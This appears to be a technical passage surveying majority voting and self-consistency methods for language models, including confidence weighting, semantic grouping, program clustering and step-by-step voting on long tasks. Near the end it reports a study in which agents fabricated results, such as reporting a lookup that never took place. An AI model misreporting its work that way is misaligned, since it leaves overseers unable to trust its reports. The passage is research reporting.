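In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers can be explained without samples influencing one another. For each set of samples, they used the model's other runs on the same question to estimate how often it gives each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the agreement in wrong votes between the simulation and the actual samples.

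For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement, so a stable preference for a particular wrong answer is enough to explain it. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78% on AIME.

The remainder may come from the procedure rather than from GPT-4.1 itself. The GPT-4.1 data came from Ding's course, where participants wrote their own prompts, while each open model ran under one fixed procedure. If different prompts lead the model to favour different wrong answers, the answers within each run will agree more than an average over the other runs predicts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure.

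### Giving confident samples more weight

A vote counts every sample equally, although the model may be more confident in some than in others. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, proposed giving each sample a weight based on a confidence score c:

weight of sample i = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

The answer with the largest total weight wins. T sets how much confidence matters compared with the number of votes, and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. Suppose three samples give answer A with confidence 0.6 and two give B with confidence 0.9. At T = 1, the unnormalized total weights are 3 × e^0.6 = 5.5 for A and 2 × e^0.9 = 4.9 for B, so A wins. At T = 0.5, they are 10.0 for A and 12.1 for B, so B wins.

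The best of their confidence scores is *P(True)*. After each chain, the model is prompted to rate its answer as 0 or 1, and the score is the probability it assigns to 1. This adds about 20 input tokens and one output token per chain, but requires access to token probabilities.

The experiments covered nine open models, from 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of reasoning questions, with T chosen for each model on a tenth of the questions. With ten samples, the weighted vote was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6 samples on average, so it needed 46% fewer samples. When both used ten samples, the weighted vote was 1.1% more accurate in relative terms, which would take a model from 70.0% to about 70.8%. This small gain is equivalent to the large reduction in samples because accuracy rises so slowly after ten samples that a plain vote needs many more to gain a fraction of a point.

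Confidence can only improve a vote if it separates right from wrong samples *on the same question*. If a model gave 95% to every answer to an easy question and 5% to every answer to a hard one, its scores could be perfectly calibrated and still leave every vote unchanged. Taubenfeld and colleagues took pairs of samples for one question, one right and one wrong, and measured how often the right one had the higher score. With P(True), it did in 62.3% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Asking the model to state its confidence as 0 or 1 gave the best-calibrated scores, but they ranked only 52.2% of pairs correctly and saved the fewest samples.

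Bahuguna found the same pattern in the odds Qwen2.5-7B gave the option letter it chose over the next most likely one. Across all samples, these odds were above about 22,000 to 1 for 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. Among samples for the same question, there was no detectable difference between right and wrong answers. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically had odds of hundreds of millions to one. The model's reasoning has probably already settled the answer by the time it writes the letter.

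Other methods score the whole chain. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu et al., 2025) introduced DeepConf, which computes a confidence score for each chain from the model's token probabilities. DeepConf can weight each chain's vote by its score, and it can also keep only the most confident chains, such as the top 10%, before the vote.

Such a strict filter needs many chains to start with. The original test used 512 per question, which left about 51 votes. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tried similar scores with 128 chains and found that they hardly changed the results of plain voting, except with the 10% filter, which left only about 13 votes and performed worse than in the original test.

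### Why the results on confidence seem to conflict

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. Six of the methods used a single signal, such as token entropy, log-probability or the length of the chain, and the seventh learned how to combine these signals. No combination beat plain voting significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce up to 14.

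The tests had very little power to detect a small gain from confidence weighting, so this result does not refute it. The weighted and plain votes differed in only 1.5% of cases, an average of fewer than four questions per combination. To pass the correction, the best result needed a p-value below 0.05/280, or about 0.00018. Even if the weighted vote won every disagreement, it would need at least 13 of them to reach that level (0.5¹³ is about 0.00012), so most combinations could not have passed.

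The size of the effect is more informative than the number of significant results. When the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time, and its average gain was 0.15 points on MATH-500 and 0.6 points on AIME. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a gain close to this, about 1%, with 1,320 questions in their smallest set and about 5,000 or more in each of the others. Both studies are consistent with a gain of less than one point.

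Differences in the models and methods may account for the rest. Half of Althoubi's models used reasoning, which can reverse what a signal means. In the learned combination for Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the final answer counted in favour of a sample with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi also used only one signal from each of six families as a weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T, which has a large effect, for each model. Without their rescaling step, the saving from P(True) fell from 46% to 32%. Althoubi did not test DeepConf's filtering.

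Confidence weighting therefore takes little extra compute and can help settle close votes, though it should be tuned and checked on your own questions. It offers little protection against a large wrong majority. If six of eight samples share a wrong answer, the two right ones need, on average, more than three times the weight of the wrong ones to win. A score that ranks 62% of pairs correctly will seldom produce that large a difference.

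### Overriding the majority

A more forceful remedy is to gather new evidence and override the majority answer if the evidence is strong enough. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one a *rescue* and the reverse a *regression*. The numbers of rescues and regressions are the help and harm counts from earlier, measured against the majority vote instead of a single answer.

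One study tested three open reasoning models on 150 problems from recent mathematics competitions, starting from a vote over 16 responses. That vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would leave more than half of the errors in place.

Ma and Zhang then collected eight more responses and overrode the vote only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer. They compared three sources for these responses: more reasoning from the same model, programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, and reasoning from another model.

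More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the voted answer. At k = 5 and k = 6 it corrected few wrong answers and introduced few errors, and at k = 7 and k = 8 it never overrode the vote. This is expected because the new responses come from the same distribution as the old ones and usually favour the same answer.

Programs did better, with 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases at k = 5, and 2.6 rescues and no regressions at k = 6. A program can still misread the question and correctly solve a different problem, and Ma and Zhang didn't establish that running the code caused the gain. Stricter thresholds also leave few overrides to evaluate. When all eight programs had to agree, they overrode the vote on only eight different questions.

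A more accurate helper model produced the most rescues, 9.0 per 100 cases at k = 5, but it did at least as well on its own. When Ma and Zhang paired the weakest of the three models with either stronger one, the combination was less accurate at every threshold than a plain vote over the helper's eight responses, and it required extra computation for the weaker model's 16 responses. It makes sense to test the stronger model alone before building an override.

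Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, tried to get more out of the same model by changing what they asked it. Their method compares the two most common answers using three sets of counts:

1. the votes for each answer in the original samples;
2. the votes in new samples where the model first states what the problem is asking;
3. the votes in new samples where the model gets one of the competing interpretations of the problem and works from it.

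For each set, the method takes the logarithm of (runner-up's votes + 1) / (leader's votes + 1), and adds the three results. It gives the second and third sets less weight if many of their samples produce some other answer. The runner-up replaces the leader only if the total is above zero.

In one of their examples, a wrong answer led the original vote 18 to 4. The runner-up won the second set 13 to 8 and the third 4 to 0. At full weight, the total is ln(5/19) + ln(14/9) + ln(5/1) = −1.34 + 0.44 + 1.61 = 0.71, so the runner-up wins. The original majority starts with a large advantage, so only fairly one-sided new evidence can overcome it.

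This cautious rule came after more direct corrections had failed. Asking the model to review its answers, or ranking answers by the model's internal activations, often changed more correct votes to wrong ones than wrong votes to correct ones. Across three model families and three mathematics tests, the cautious rule never lowered overall accuracy. On high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from about 78.5% to 82.5%, roughly 22% of the gain possible from picking a correct answer whenever one was sampled.

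## Voting on code, summaries and other free-form answers

Counting votes requires matching answers, but good summaries of the same report almost never use the same words, and correct programs rarely have the same code. If you sample eight summaries, each will usually get one vote. Instead, you can group answers by meaning, ask a model to pick the consensus, or choose the answer most similar to the rest. You can also run programs and compare their behavior.

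### Grouping answers by meaning

You can vote on free-form answers by grouping those that mean the same thing and returning one answer from the largest group. In an example from *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), "The capital of France is Paris" and a chattier reply that also names Paris count as the same answer.

You can group answers with an *entailment model*, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other. "The drug lowers blood pressure" follows from "The drug lowers blood pressure but can damage the kidneys", but the second doesn't follow from the first, so they go in different groups.

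A method that takes less computation compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) starts a group with the first response and adds every other response whose similarity to that first one reaches a threshold. It then repeats this with the first ungrouped response until every response has a group.

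With this method, the order of the responses can change the winner. Suppose the responses are one copy of answer A, two of B, two of C and four of D. B is similar enough to be grouped with either A or C, but A and C are not similar enough to be grouped with each other. If A comes first, both Bs join its group, the Cs form a group of two, and D wins with four votes. If a B comes first, the other B, A and both Cs join its group, which beats D by five votes to four.

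The result also depends on how finely you group the answers. In *Calibrated?* (2026), a model groups medical answers by clinical meaning and is told to put answers together if they recommend the same drug or the same class of drug. If four answers recommend paracetamol, three ibuprofen and two naproxen, paracetamol wins when you group by drug. Ibuprofen and naproxen belong to the same class, so they win five to four when you group by class. Both groupings are valid, so you need to choose the level of detail that matters for your use before you count.

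Two long answers seldom agree on every claim, so you can split each answer into single claims and vote on those instead. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) clusters the claims from all the sampled answers, treats those in large clusters as more likely to be true, and uses them to score the full answers. However, this method treats a true detail as unreliable if it appears in only one sample.

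*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) clustered the embeddings of whole answers and returned the answer nearest the centre of the largest cluster. This raised accuracy by up to 17 points on MATH-500 and up to 4 on HumanEval, compared with picking an answer at random. On news summaries, it added only about one point of ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE can miss improvements that use different words from the reference, so the real gain may be larger.

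### Asking a model to pick the consensus

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, left the comparison to the language model itself:

1. Sample several responses, usually eight.
2. Number them and put them all in one prompt.
3. Ask the model to select the most consistent response "based on majority consensus".
4. Return the response whose number the model gives.

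This needs no rule for extracting or matching answers, and the extra call has a long input but a very short output. The table shows results for Google's PaLM 2-L. GovReport tests summaries of long government reports, scored here by ROUGE-1, and TruthfulQA measures how often answers to open questions are truthful. The last row shows the score from always picking the best of the eight responses.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GovReport | TruthfulQA |
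|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.7 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Random sample | 82.9 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 62.9 |
| Counted vote | 90.4 | 37.9 | – | – |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 90.2 | 37.4 | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Best of the eight | 96.2 | 57.2 | 46.1 | 93.8 |

On tasks where votes can be counted, the model's choice was about as accurate as a counted vote. On free-form tasks, it scored higher than greedy decoding but far below the best available response. Asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised the GovReport score to 42.4, so detail was a better criterion than agreement for that task, at least as measured by ROUGE.

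Shuffling the eight responses hardly changed the average results. On GSM8K, accuracy over five random orders had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The model may still have picked different responses in different orders, because changes in individual choices can cancel out in the average.

The number of responses matters more. GSM8K accuracy fell when the prompt held 16 responses instead of 8, and Chen, Aksitov and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with counting and with such a long prompt. Ontalvilla and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. With Llama 3.1-8B, the method's HumanEval score fell by about two points as responses were added, and on tasks with long answers there were eventually too many responses to fit in the prompt. The method also returns no vote count, so you can't use the vote margin to flag doubtful answers.

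Developers of coding agents have met this limit too. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real software repositories, and many systems generate several patches and select one. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), Augment Agent shows the candidate patches to OpenAI's o1 and asks for the majority solution. TRAE's developers copied this approach but dropped it when adding candidates lowered performance. TRAE now groups patches by their syntax trees, which ignore formatting, and an agent checks the most common patch with software tools. TRAE scored 75.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Augment 70.4%, but the systems differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the selection method.

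### Choosing the answer closest to the rest

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding*, an older method from machine translation, scores each candidate by its average similarity to all the samples and returns the highest scorer. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, write the rule as

ŷ = argmax over y′ of (1/N) Σᵢ G(yᵢ, y′)

where y₁ to y_N are the samples, y′ is a candidate taken from them, and G is any measure of similarity. The "risk" in the name is the expected error of a candidate if the model's own samples stand in for the truth.

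Suppose three summaries have these similarities:

| | A | B | C | Average similarity to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | 0.45 |

The method returns B, although no two summaries match. The table leaves out each summary's similarity to itself because it adds the same amount to every score.

Majority voting is the special case where G is 1 if two final answers are identical and 0 if they differ. A candidate's score is then the share of samples that give its answer. If three samples answer 25, 25 and 40, the scores are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and 25 wins.

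The choice of G introduces biases. Bertsch and colleagues cite studies in which BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, favoured short sentences, and COMET, a neural measure, led to more errors in names and numbers because it is not sensitive enough to them. Selection also improves the output most on the measure used to select it, so evaluation is more reliable with a different measure or human readers. For business documents, *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) combines embedding similarity with ROUGE to account for both meaning and wording.

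The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. If the comparison function G is symmetric, 8 samples need 28 comparisons and 64 need 2,016, which takes a lot of compute when each comparison runs a neural network. A measure that needs less compute can remove the weaker candidates first.

Choosing among samples can't give a better answer than the best sample, but some answers have parts that can be recombined. Suppose three samples are the lists {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Each item appears in two of the three, so a majority vote on each item gives {a, b, c}, which none of the samples gave. This list differs from each sample by one item, while {a, b} differs from each of the other two samples by two. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) builds answers this way from the structure of the samples and reports better results than choosing among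 the texts.

### Running programs and grouping them by behaviour

Programs can be compared by running them. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, ran its candidate programs on the same inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and favoured the larger groups. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the model write test cases as well, each with an input and an expected output. CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by

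number of programs × number of tests they pass

In the CodeT paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same set, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore returns one of the first two. With 100 programs per problem from an early OpenAI model, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. The paper's version of AlphaCode's grouping, which ignores the tests' expected outputs, reached 55.1%.

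CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely behave alike, an idea *UCoder* (2025) states as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) found that their models often agreed on wrong programs too, though voting still helped. They scored each program by the number of outputs it shared with the other programs over all inputs, which is minimum Bayes risk with matching outputs as the similarity. On LiveCodeBench contest problems, a single program from the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right 30.8% of the time, and the one chosen from 64 was right 41.2%. They used the benchmark's own test inputs, so a system that has to invent its inputs may gain less.

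Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, tested three Gemini models with 50 programs and 50 model-written inputs per problem. They report that the best behaviour-based method beat a strict output vote by 19 to 52 points. But the strict vote discards any program that crashes on any input, and even a correct program may crash on some of the model-written inputs because they lie outside the problem's scope. The table also gives the accuracy of greedy decoding and of taking the first sample with valid syntax. All the models used medium thinking, except for the greedy programs and the first valid samples on HumanEval+, which Jiang and colleagues generated once per model and reused at every thinking level.

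| Model and test | Greedy | First valid sample | Strict vote | Grouping by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Pro, HumanEval+ | 93.9% | 97.0% | 77.4% | 97.6% |
| 3 Flash, HumanEval+ | 95.7% | 96.3% | 65.9% | 96.3% |
| 3.1 Flash Lite, HumanEval+ | 75.6% | 90.9% | 43.9% | 92.7% |
| 3.1 Pro, MBPP+ | 96.6% | 95.8% | 75.4% | 95.8% |
| 3 Flash, MBPP+ | 95.2% | 92.6% | 51.3% | 91.8% |
| 3.1 Flash Lite, MBPP+ | 91.3% | 91.8% | 41.0% | 91.3% |

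Grouping programs by behaviour changed accuracy by −1.9 to +1.8 points compared with using the first valid sample, across all 18 combinations of model, thinking level and test. These models had little to gain because, on average, 38 to 48 of the 50 programs already behaved identically, whereas Qwen's programs were wrong more than two thirds of the time.

The choice of inputs mattered more than the voting rule. A program that finds the largest number in a list but starts its search from 0 is right on [3, 7, 5] and wrong on [−4, −2], so only a list of negative numbers distinguishes it from a correct program. For 3 Flash, on the 142 problems where every way of producing inputs worked, grouping by behaviour was right 86.6% of the time using only the examples in the problem description and 89.4% using random inputs. Accuracy was 95.8% when the model wrote the inputs directly and 97.2% when it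 first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates. Most of the benefit came from the first ten inputs.

With poor inputs, voting may do worse than taking one sample. One likely reason is that this method returns the shortest program in the winning group. If no input tests a special case, that group can include a short program that ignores the case.

### When a checker makes voting unnecessary

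If you have a trusted test suite with correct outputs, you can run every candidate and return one that passes, so one correct program is enough even if all the others agree on a different output. If each sample has a 5% chance of being right, at least one of 50 independent samples will be right 92% of the time. A vote would usually fail in this case if the wrong programs behaved alike. In Launer and colleagues' experiment, at least one of the 64 programs was right on 48.9% of problems, so a perfect checker would have beaten the vote by nearly eight percentage points.

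A proof checker does the same for formal mathematics. It verifies every step, so one accepted proof is enough to establish the formal statement, whatever the other samples contain. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, just as they have to check that a test suite covers the cases that matter.

Running the tests for a whole software repository can be slow or impractical. *SWE-Master* (2026) selects patches with a model trained to predict the results of test runs. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, but more than a quarter of the patches it predicted would pass failed, so the model is useful for ranking candidates but doesn't replace the tests.

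### When the programs share a misreading

Engineers tried voting among programs long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested this method in 1986 with 27 programmers and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

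*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. It tested 48 agent-written programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 10, the points fit, but every program with this mistake reports that they don't. Writing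 the programs in different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting easily removes an error that only one program makes. When two of the three programs share a mistake, they outvote the other one, and almost a third of all possible trios still failed on some inputs.

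*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 contest problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

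More inputs won't expose a mistake that every program makes, because the outputs will still match. Model-written tests may contain the same misreading of the specification, so someone who knows what it means has to supply the expected outputs. If the programs fall into several groups based on their outputs, the inputs on which the groups disagree are good ones to ask that person about.

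## Voting at every step of a long task

In a long task, each step builds on the one before, so a single mistake can spoil the outcome. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, all s steps are right with probability pˢ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.8%, a 1,000-step task succeeds 13.5% of the time, and a million-step task practically never does.

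Voting on complete outputs is impractical for long tasks because long outputs rarely match. Suppose a task has 5,000 steps, each right 99.8% of the time. The fully correct sequence is still the most likely output, so a vote over enough runs would select it. But only about one run in 22,000 gets every step right, so getting two matching correct outputs would take more than 40,000 runs on average. Single steps match far more often, which makes it practical to vote on each one before moving to the next.

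### One step per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER that votes this way. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

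For each move, MAKER does the following:

1. Send the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and ask for the next move and the resulting position.
2. Discard the response if it is too long or badly formatted, and draw another.
3. Otherwise, count its move and position together as one vote.
4. Stop when one answer has k more votes than any other, and pass its position to the next step.

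Each call's prompt leaves out the earlier reasoning, so it stays short however long the task is. Unlike Adaptive-Consistency, the voting rule requires the same lead however many votes have come in.

### How large a lead the vote needs

Suppose each sample is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. When the right answer wins, it has j + k votes and the wrong one has j, and any particular order of those votes has probability pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever j is. Those are the right answer's odds of winning, so

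step success = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the whole task succeeds with that probability raised to the power s. Setting the result equal to a target t and solving for k gives

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

For a long task, t^(−1/s) − 1 is close to ln(1/t)/s, so the required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s. Adding one vote to the lead allows a task about p/(1 − p) times as long with the same chance of success.

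The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 steps. If p = 0.998 and k = 2, each vote goes wrong about four times in a million, which gives 4.2 expected errors over the whole task and about a 1.5% chance of none. If k = 3, each vote goes wrong about eight times in a billion, and the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time.

The third vote adds little computation. Each sample changes the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 = 0.996 on average, so reaching a lead of three takes an average of 3/0.996, or about 3.01, calls per step. The table shows the lead and the average number of calls per step needed for a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

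| Success rate per sample | 1,000 steps: lead | Calls per step | 1,048,575 steps: lead | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 3.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 125 | 42 | 210 |

These figures depend on several assumptions, including that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer. In that case, p must be above one half. If it is below, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A single rival is the worst case, though, because wrong votes scattered across several answers are easier to outvote.

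The samples also have to be independent, and p has to be the same at every step. The last assumption is the most fragile, because an average over a million steps can hide one bad step. If p is 0.4 at just one step, the right answer wins there 23% of the time with k = 3 and 8% with k = 6, and the whole task can't succeed more often than that. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. With unlimited votes, the chance of a wrong majority equals the chance that something the samples share has pushed p below one half.

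### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a random subset of steps. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the smaller gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. When they ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both runs. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the model's errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.2%, each run would contain only about 20 errors, too few to reveal a handful of steps in a million that the model repeatedly gets wrong.

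For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues set k = 3 and discarded responses that reached 750 tokens. They drew the first sample for each step at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1. They report that the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the formula predicts.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but the wrong responses took disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. They then wrote the resulting position in two ways, so the vote counted them as two separate answers. This split probably helped the right answer, whose lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples afterwards.

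Discarding suspicious responses, called red-flagging, mattered most for such shared errors. About 10% of responses longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one example, the model treated a disk that lay under another as free to move. It found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

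Long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much. To measure shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such steps. There were many more when they allowed long responses and used software that repaired bad formatting. Discarding the flagged responses removed some of the excess. The stricter software also rejected any position that didn't list all 20 disks exactly once, so it caught some mistakes as well as bad formatting.

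### What the puzzle leaves out

The prompt contained the complete strategy. If the previous move didn't involve disk 1, the model had to move disk 1 to the next peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve disk 1. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to separate failures of execution from failures of planning, so the run tested only whether a model can carry out instructions a million times.

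They also fixed the steps in advance, but most real tasks don't come already divided. In a preliminary test, gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones itself, and the system voted on both the splits and the answers. As k increased, accuracy rose to 100% on problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% on those with six-digit numbers. This is promising, but multiplication has a known structure and exact answers.

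A short program solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly at almost no cost. Meyerson and colleagues defend the puzzle as a testbed because anyone can make it longer and check every step. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but when you can specify a task's steps this exactly, a program is usually the better choice. Voting at every step is more useful when each step needs some reading or judgement but still has one right answer, such as matching a line on an invoice to a clause in a contract.

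### When certain steps are nearly always wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a much shorter puzzle on which step-by-step voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and they have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. As in the Hanoi run, the prompt supplied the strategy.

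On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but from n = 12 it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. These errors are systematic, so taking more votes still gives the wrong answer.

Most of the mistakes were in copying. When a red checker joined a long row of red ones, o4-mini tended to leave one out, which made the board a cell too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue checker. Numbering the checkers, as the disks are numbered in the Hanoi prompt, might prevent these errors, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test it.

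Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD) first draws n ordinary votes on a step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model write out the next eight steps, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the previous one. It discards any continuation that contradicts the step already taken. Each remaining continuation casts one vote on the current step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

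Starting a step earlier helps because a step that is hard at the beginning of a response can be easy in the middle of one. On its hardest step with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there. When it started one step earlier, it got each of the two steps right 74% of the time, and the hard step was nearly always right when the earlier one was. Discarding the continuations that get the earlier step wrong therefore leaves votes that are almost all correct.

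The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs.

| Checkers per side | Steps | One sample per step | Vote with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Combining votes from different starting points contributed most. Removing this step cut o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from 76% to zero. Removing the lookahead cut the rate to 28%, and keeping contradictory continuations cut it to 52%.

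The comparison is less damaging to MAKER than it looks, because the baseline used MAKER's voting rule but didn't discard flagged responses. Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear how well flagging would catch systematic errors, but software could easily reject a board with a missing checker by counting the checkers, just as Meyerson and colleagues' software checked for all 20 disks. This would probably have prevented errors on many of the hard steps with almost no extra computation, though it would not catch a wrong move that leaves a valid board.

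LEAD also uses many more tokens than ordinary voting, about 7 million per solution compared with 1.5 million for o4-mini at n = 13. The lookahead starts only if the first votes disagree, so it doesn't catch a mistake they all share. To make disagreement more likely, Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes to 70 for GPT-5.2 at n = 17. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles but used about 44 million tokens on each.

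You could instead spend the extra tokens on longer reasoning at each step. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two options in a simplified mathematical model. With a large enough budget, voting does better if errors shared by all samples are rarer than errors that remain however long one agent reasons. When a model nearly always gets a step wrong, shared errors are common, so longer reasoning is more likely to be the better choice.

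### Step-by-step voting in real work

There is little evidence from practical tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that checks invoices, routes support tickets and analyses contracts. It divides a job into about six to eight actions, runs each action on several models, groups the answers by meaning and takes the largest group. If the vote is close, it collects as many as 13 answers. In one example, it compared an invoice for $47,832.15 with the contract and found an overcharge of $234.18.

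The headline claim is 3.4 errors per million actions, starting from models that are wrong 5% of the time. But according to an appendix, the error figures come from the binomial formula for independent votes, and the paper gives no number of test cases. The models' errors also weren't independent, since Patel and colleagues put the error correlation between different model families at about 0.08. With that correlation, their own formula for correlated errors allows about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate.

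Real tasks also go wrong in ways that a vote on each step can't fix. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required looking things up. Where they could measure it, the fault typically entered in the first fifth of the run. Of all the faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place. In 56 of the runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so restarting from an earlier state would only have repeated it.

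A language model annotated the records without a human check, and the study didn't test voting. Still, it points to a difference from the Hanoi run, where every step began with a correct strategy and, as it turned out, a correct position. If the plan is wrong, every sample at every later step starts from the same mistake, so the samples can agree at each step and still produce a wrong result. The plan and the task description therefore need their own check before voting begins, ideally by someone who knows what the task was meant to achieve.

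## Voting across different prompts and different models

Resampling a prompt can't correct an error that the prompt causes, as in question B from the example table. A prompt ensemble asks the question in several wordings, so that answers from the good wordings can outvote answers from the bad ones. If the model gets the question wrong with every wording, as in question C, a different model may still get it right.

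### Building a prompt ensemble

The procedure has five steps:

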